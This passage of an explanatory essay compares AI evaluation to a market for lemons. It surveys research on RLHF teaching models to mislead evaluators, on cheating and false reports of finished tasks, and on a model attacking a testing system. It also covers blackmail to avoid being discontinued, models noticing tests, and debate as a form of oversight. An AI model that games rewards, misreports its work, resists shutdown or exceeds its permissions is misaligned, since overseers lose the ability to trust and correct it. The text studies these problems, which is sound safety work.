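| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than they would have been by guessing at random. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not making less effort.

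Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but readers found the trained version's inventions more convincing. Its arguments were also less often self-contradictory. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first. One of its programs passed all four of a student's tests, and the student was certain it was correct, but it passed only 27 percent of the full set of tests.

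To check that the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. Whether reinforcement learning produces misleading answers therefore depends on what it rewards. But overall approval rose only slightly or even fell, partly because the question-answering model had not been trained to explain itself well. A developer who compared the models by approval alone could have picked the one that was right less often.

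One weakness of the question-answering result is that the texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), more than the 4,096 that the model, Llama 2, was built to take in at a time. When the model couldn't take in a whole text, it had limited room to get better at answering questions about it, so more persuasive arguments may have been the easiest way to raise its score. It had some room, though, since training on true correctness did improve its answers.

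The programming reward was also weaker than it had to be. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, and training with all of them would have produced a better model. The result applies to work that has no such tests, and to people who have only a few minutes to check it.

### Why errors may gather where reviewers miss them

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, applies similar reasoning to AI systems that do research. It examines a plan to have AI agents do more and more of the research into making AI safe. Each generation of agents would help people judge whether the next one was safe to use.

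Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even without scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal of its own and sabotages the research.

The argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding whether an honesty test on today's model reveals anything about a more capable one. If developers train agents on human verdicts about such questions, training and review will both remove the mistakes that people notice. The remaining mistakes will be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

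Suppose a draft report contains ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones. They find ten errors and miss ten. Training then removes nine of the obvious errors from the agent's drafts but none of the subtle ones. Reviewers now find about two errors in a draft and miss about nine. If they judge the agent by how many errors they find, it seems to have improved fivefold, although the reports they approve contain almost as many errors as before.

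Human researchers also want to please reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this pressure to be stronger for AI. They also expect AI errors to be harder to recognize, because many will not resemble human ones. In their example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce research so quickly that reviewers may have to rush.

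Even if every paper is sound, people can be too confident in what the papers show together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming, but all share an assumption.

Suppose a reader gives even odds that a system is scheming, and each paper's result is half as likely from a scheming system as from an honest one. Ten independent papers would lower the chance of scheming to about one in a thousand. But suppose the papers share an assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false, and that if it is false, a scheming system would produce the same good results as an honest one. The chance of scheming is then about 17 percent, and a hundred more papers with the same assumption would hardly lower it.

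Scientists in other fields make such mistakes too. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety research can rely on this kind of correction, because people might release a dangerous system before discovering the error.

This is an argument about what could happen, with no estimate of how often it would. It is weakest for research that people or computers can check, such as a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that many errors in AI research are still relatively easy to catch.

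### How often models cheat

Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, as evidence that current models already produce misleading work. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of coding tasks that had no honest solution. In Apollo Research's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model falsely reported completing an impossible programming task in 29 percent of attempts.

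In the same tests, two earlier versions of Claude Opus also cheated 45 percent of the time. When testers told the models not to cheat, the rate fell to 12.5 percent for Opus 4.7 but only to 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6, so the newer model followed the instruction much better. OpenAI's newer model, by contrast, did worse than GPT-5.4, which had made the false report in only 7 percent of attempts.

Both tests leave the model no way to succeed honestly, so the rates in ordinary work should be much lower. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports a rate of about one in 400 for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees. In those cases, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results. At that rate, a company that gave the model 10,000 tasks a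 week would have about 25 such cases to find.

Much of the research since 2024 has studied agents whose work a program checks, because this makes cheating easier to count. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that breaks the rules or goes beyond the task. The term does not imply an intention to deceive. Every model AISI examined cheated in some of its cybersecurity tests. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which AISI takes as a sign that how developers train a model matters a great deal.

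A setup error made one of AISI's tests impossible to solve. The model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing system, and set off a security alert. Asking models about such behavior afterwards did not reliably detect it. They did not always admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't end it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the instructions did not mention cheating, 37 percent of the apparent successes involved it, such as looking up a published solution. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure, cheating fell from 33 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches toward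 probing the testing system.

Cheating can spread between agents that work together, even without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated.

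Catching the cheat did not solve the problem. After seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34 percent of Vaid's agents still cheated. Some copied a method they had seen fail, whereas new laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation copied the methods of successful laboratories.

### Whether training has to produce cheating

In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, compared how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Each model worked through 25 scenarios and attempted each version five times. An agent cheated if it tampered with the scoring, reached its goal in a way that defeated the purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. For example, one agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another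 team was still using.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the ranking of the best models means little. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. But neither problem could explain a nearly eightyfold difference between the lowest and highest rates.

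That difference is strong evidence that training on scores need not produce frequent cheating. Developers of all such models rely on reinforcement learning, and some have kept cheating rare. Companies have also reduced cheating over time. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent with Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 models all cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

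The low rates also suggest that good conduct can extend beyond the cases a developer trained on. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, which prevents a model from doing well by memorizing the right responses. But developers may have trained their models on similar situations, and a model that behaved well only when it recognized a test would also get a low rate.

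Making cheating harder also helps. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), simple changes that closed loopholes cut the cheating rate from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent of attempts, and agents completed as many tasks as before. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones. Thaman suggests that current training suppresses cheating only when models can solve the task honestly.

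Bad behavior learned in one setting also carries over to others. Faisal reports research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen a successful cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no earlier work. The programming model that Wen and colleagues trained wrote faulty programs that passed the students' tests, even though it had never seen those tests.

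The comparison is weaker evidence against Bowkis and colleagues' argument. Gray Swan can count deleted files and tampered scores because it knows what happened in each run, and developers can detect and penalize the same things in training. A persuasive but mistaken judgement about a safety experiment leaves no such trace, so a model that never tampers with a score might still make many such mistakes.

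Training on tasks that people can check might also improve work on tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but point out that nobody can confirm it directly without a way to judge that work. They propose giving agents research problems that people solved only after the agents' training data ended. The testers would know the right conclusions, so they could catch mistakes that a reviewer might have missed.

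## Whether an evaluator who cannot check AI output is in the position of a lemons buyer

An evaluator who cannot check an AI's report has to judge it by how it looks, much as Akerlof's buyer judges a car. The car's seller knows whether it is a lemon, but it is less clear that anyone knows where the report is wrong.

### Who knows about the errors

Models have some information about their own mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked two models how confident they were in their answers to questions such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Claude Sonnet had been more confident in the right one about 73 percent of the time, and Gemini about 68 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, and a car seller who always knew which of two cars was better would score 100.

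An evaluator can uncover part of the hidden information by asking an AI the same question many times. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran an AI fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and took its most common verdict. That verdict was right for 88 percent of the sentences. It was right for only about 60 percent of the 280 sentences on which the runs disagreed most, and for about 92 percent of the rest. But about 8 percent of the more consistent verdicts were still wrong, and nothing distinguished them from the correct ones.

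The developer is closer to Akerlof's seller. It has usually run more tests than its customers have, so it knows more about how often the model fails, even if it can't say which answers are wrong.

### How the harm arises

In Akerlof's market, buyers who doubt a car's quality sensibly offer less, which drives away the owners of good cars and causes the market to collapse. An AI model does not withhold good answers because the price is too low. During training, the harm comes from evaluators who trust its output too much, because their approval changes what the model produces.

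The people in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved more wrong answers after the model's training than before it. If evaluators gave the same score to every answer they could not check, training would have nothing to select for, and the model would become neither more accurate nor more misleading. The participants in Erlei and colleagues' experiment also discounted too little when most systems were lemons.

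A customer deciding whether to use a finished model is more like the car buyer. Suppose an AI summary of a contract saves a law firm $80 of a lawyer's time, and a missing clause costs the firm $2,000 on average. If 3 percent of summaries miss a clause, the expected loss is $60 per summary and the firm should use them. If 5 percent do, the expected loss is $100 and the firm should refuse them all, although 95 in every 100 are sound. The sound summaries go unused because the firm cannot tell them from the faulty ones, just as good cars go unsold in Akerlof's market because buyers cannot tell them from lemons.

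### Changing the producer

Unlike a car buyer, who cannot change how the factory builds cars, an AI developer can retrain its model. In tests, some models from early 2025 blackmailed people to avoid being discontinued. Leike (2026), who works on AI safety at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that the company added training data aimed at such behavior, and that the behavior fell to practically zero in its models from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward.

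That repair was possible because people recognize blackmail when they read it. Leike warns that once models act in ways people can't follow, developers will be trying to improve a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust.

An evaluator who cannot check AI output might have to judge the producer instead of the product. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives the example of a manager who reviews an employee's code. The review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee has deliberately hidden. It is still good enough if the manager has other reasons to believe the employee isn't hiding any.

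With AI, such reasons could come from studying a model's internal workings or its behavior on easier problems. Suppose people can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives some evidence about level 3. Carlsmith notes that this does not work on a model that is deliberately misleading its testers. Most customers also lack the access this test requires, so they depend on the developer or an outside tester.

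### Applying the market remedies

A model owns nothing, so its developer or the company selling the service has to pay for any warranty on its work, and can then improve or replace the model. Suppose an AI service prepares tax returns, and one return in a hundred contains an error that costs the customer $500, an average of $5 per return. A developer that had to pay for every error would gain by spending up to $5 per return to prevent them all. If customers discover only one error in ten, the developer expects to pay only 50 cents per return and has little reason to spend more than that on prevention.

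A court could make up the difference by awarding ten times the damage, but this would not work for errors that nobody ever finds or that would cost the developer more than it owns.

Reputation has to belong to the developer, because a version of a model may be on sale for only a few months. In Gray Swan's tests, Google's Gemini 4 models cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so one version's record can be a poor guide to the next. The developer still has a reputation to protect, as a restaurant chain does, which gives it a strong reason to fix faults that show up quickly, such as scripts that crash. If a missing clause causes trouble only after three years, the developer may have replaced the model several times, and customers have less reason to hold the mistake against the current one.

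Certification has the same problem with new versions, because a certificate covers only the model that was tested. It also matters who pays the testers. Gujarat's pollution auditors became far more truthful when a central fund paid them and factories no longer chose them. AI developers could also pay for testing through a central fund, without choosing the testers. Testers who take no money from developers avoid this conflict of interest, but they may still need a developer's permission to examine a model before its release, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

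Models can also sometimes recognize a test and behave better during it. Leike reports that Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice tests. An outside tester who saw only the model's answers could not have done that.

Developers could also disclose their own test results, but Erlei and colleagues point out that developers can choose which ones to publish. Buyers should treat a missing result as bad news, but only if they know that the developer ran the test. Requiring every developer to publish results from the same tests would solve this for anything a test can measure. Where there is no agreed test, the rule would not help because there would be no result to disclose.

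### Correcting the average without checking every answer

In Greenwald and Stiglitz's model, the government does not need to know the quality of any particular car, because a random sample can show whether a tax or subsidy is raising the average. Their theorem is about markets, not AI training, but a developer can likewise check a random sample of outputs to see whether a change in training is raising their average quality.

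In the earlier training example, evaluators approved 55 percent of plain answers and 72.5 percent of answers with quotations and statistics, although half of the answers in each style were right. Suppose experts carefully check 400 random answers in each style. Their estimate of the share that is right will probably be within five percentage points of the truth for each style. They will find that quotations and statistics raise approval without raising accuracy. The developer can then subtract 17.5 points from the score of every answer that contains them, and training will no longer favor that style.

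Like the tax on schooling in Spence's job market, the deduction applies to something everyone can see, so applying it doesn't require knowing which answers are right. Training may then favor another style that evaluators like, so the experts have to keep sampling.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare catastrophic errors. If one answer in 10,000 contains such an error, a sample of 400 has only a 4 percent chance of including one. To have a 95 percent chance, the experts would need to check about 30,000 answers, which would cost $3 million at $100 each. They can do better if they know where to look, for example by focusing on questions that the model answers inconsistently.

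Having experts check a sample of the output doesn't reveal errors that the experts can't recognize. If they share the evaluators' blind spots, a larger sample only makes the evaluators more confident in a wrong estimate of average quality.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

The number of such errors depends partly on how hard it is to check work compared with doing it. Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, argued that checking is usually easier. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well. Leike concluded that people could hand much of AI safety research to AI and concentrate on evaluating the results.

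Leike's example from research is NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A typical paper there takes more than 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours to review. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they made the same decision on 77 percent of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on about 62 percent, and because agreement doesn't show that either committee was right.

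Leike accepted that checking something is not always easier than making it, and gave a market for lemons as one exception. Few buyers of dietary supplements have the laboratory equipment to find out what is in them, and he noted that low-quality products often flood such markets. He also left open whether checking a program is easier than writing it when the reviewer cannot safely run it.

Critics reply that the favorable examples are not typical. People tend to hold competitions and hire contractors for things they know how to judge, so everyday experience contains few of the hard cases. Critics also point out that confirming a particular security flaw in a program is much easier than ruling out all flaws, because a reviewer can confirm a reported flaw by following one path through the program but would have to consider every path to rule out the rest.

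Defenders of Leike's view answer that a reviewer can send back anything too complicated to check and ask for a simpler version. A second AI can also help by finding flaws and pointing them out, but if it reports none, the reviewer has to decide whether to believe it.

Carlsmith takes a position between these two, because he thinks the answer depends on the kind of research. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's error rate, and is easy to judge. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but experiments and mathematics have helped scientists agree on a great deal. He worries most about what he calls conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include philosophy and parts of AI safety, such as working out how a future system might become dangerous. The theory of relativity does not count, since physicists could test its predictions.

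He hopes that AI can do the testable research first and use the results to find better ways of judging the rest. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful about this order. Even a routine experiment involves judgement calls, such as which behaviors to look for and how to interpret them, so researchers face hard-to-check decisions from the start.

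### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics shows how much changes when a reliable check exists. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-made disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short route along the edges always connects any two corners of a many-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) describes the release and counts the conjecture among the two big open problems in optimization. The proof passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal argument. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) covers a second case from early December, in which an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. The main result of that disproof is also proved in Lean.

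Nobody has to trust the model that wrote such a proof, because Lean rejects incorrect proofs however convincing they look. Training on Lean's results therefore rewards correctness, which is the quality people want. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

Progress has been much slower on work without a clear test of success. Leike wrote in 2026 that Anthropic had not made much headway on the hardest tasks of this kind, despite working on them for much of 2025. He remained optimistic about AI safety research, partly because researchers have found ways to measure progress in many of its areas. He also expects that experts will be able to understand the work of an AI that is about as good at research as they are.

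### Experiments with debate

Debate is a way to help an evaluator who cannot find flaws alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on unfamiliar questions about science and technology in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. Other participants heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some cases and the false one in others.

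*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a similar comparison with claims about COVID-19. In both experiments, debate made people more accurate and a single adviser did not:

| Experiment | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
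| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

A coin toss would be right half the time, so 57.6 percent accuracy is still a poor basis for an important decision. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Results were mixed when an AI was the judge. In one set of tests, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

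Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They gave programming problems and logic puzzles to five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and also criticized it, and the weaker model judged the answer. The criticism helped in three pairs, where it lowered the judges' approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points.

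In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarize its objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that debate helps by pointing the judge to something it can check, such as an input that makes a program fail. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a single critique may work as well as a long debate.

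It is uncertain how this will change as models improve. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models write answers that are harder to criticize, but that they are also better critics. They also cite a study in which every supervision method tested, including debate, worked less often as the supervised system became stronger.

Debate can also improve training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7 percent, and accuracy stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the known answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Developers who have no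 known answers cannot tell when to stop training, so the lasting accuracy matters more to them than the slightly higher peak.

In early trials, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections, and the judge sided with it almost every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to at most 150 words, which also left less room for complicated but valid objections. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate does not yet offer a good solution when many studies share a mistaken assumption.

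### Experiments with AI assistants

Developers can give evaluators an AI assistant, or divide the work between people and AI, instead of staging a debate. Jain and colleagues did both with their AI fact-checker. They kept its verdict when its 50 runs mostly agreed and gave people the 280 sentences on which the runs disagreed most. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7 to 89.3 percent, because people were right about 71 percent of those sentences, compared with 60 percent for the AI. When people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent.

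Showing people the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence led them to rely on the AI too much. Even showing them only the evidence stopped helping as they gained practice, so help that works for beginners may not work for experienced evaluators.

Other experiments found the same tendency to follow the AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one kind of help raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the AI got right, but made no significant difference on those it got wrong.

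Shi and colleagues found that help from an AI could make people worse at catching its errors. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. On the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, groups of three people were right 36.7 percent of the time without help, but only 20.6 percent of the time when they saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons. With help, they also recognized 81 percent of dangerous plans, compared with 90 percent without it. Shi and colleagues did not design these comparisons to isolate the effect of the help, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

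Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 percent with help and 62.5 percent without, because people did better where Sonnet was right. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice that evaluators had become less useful as a check on the AI. Without help, either the people or Sonnet was right on 78 percent of the questions, but the methods Shi and colleagues tested for choosing between their answers did no better on average than the more accurate of the two alone.

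*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person accept an AI's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. The answer's persuasiveness would play no role in the decision. If each check passes at most half of false claims, and the checks are independent, ten of them let through fewer than one false claim in a thousand. Such checks are hard to find for a question like whether a safety test on today's model gives any evidence about a more capable one.
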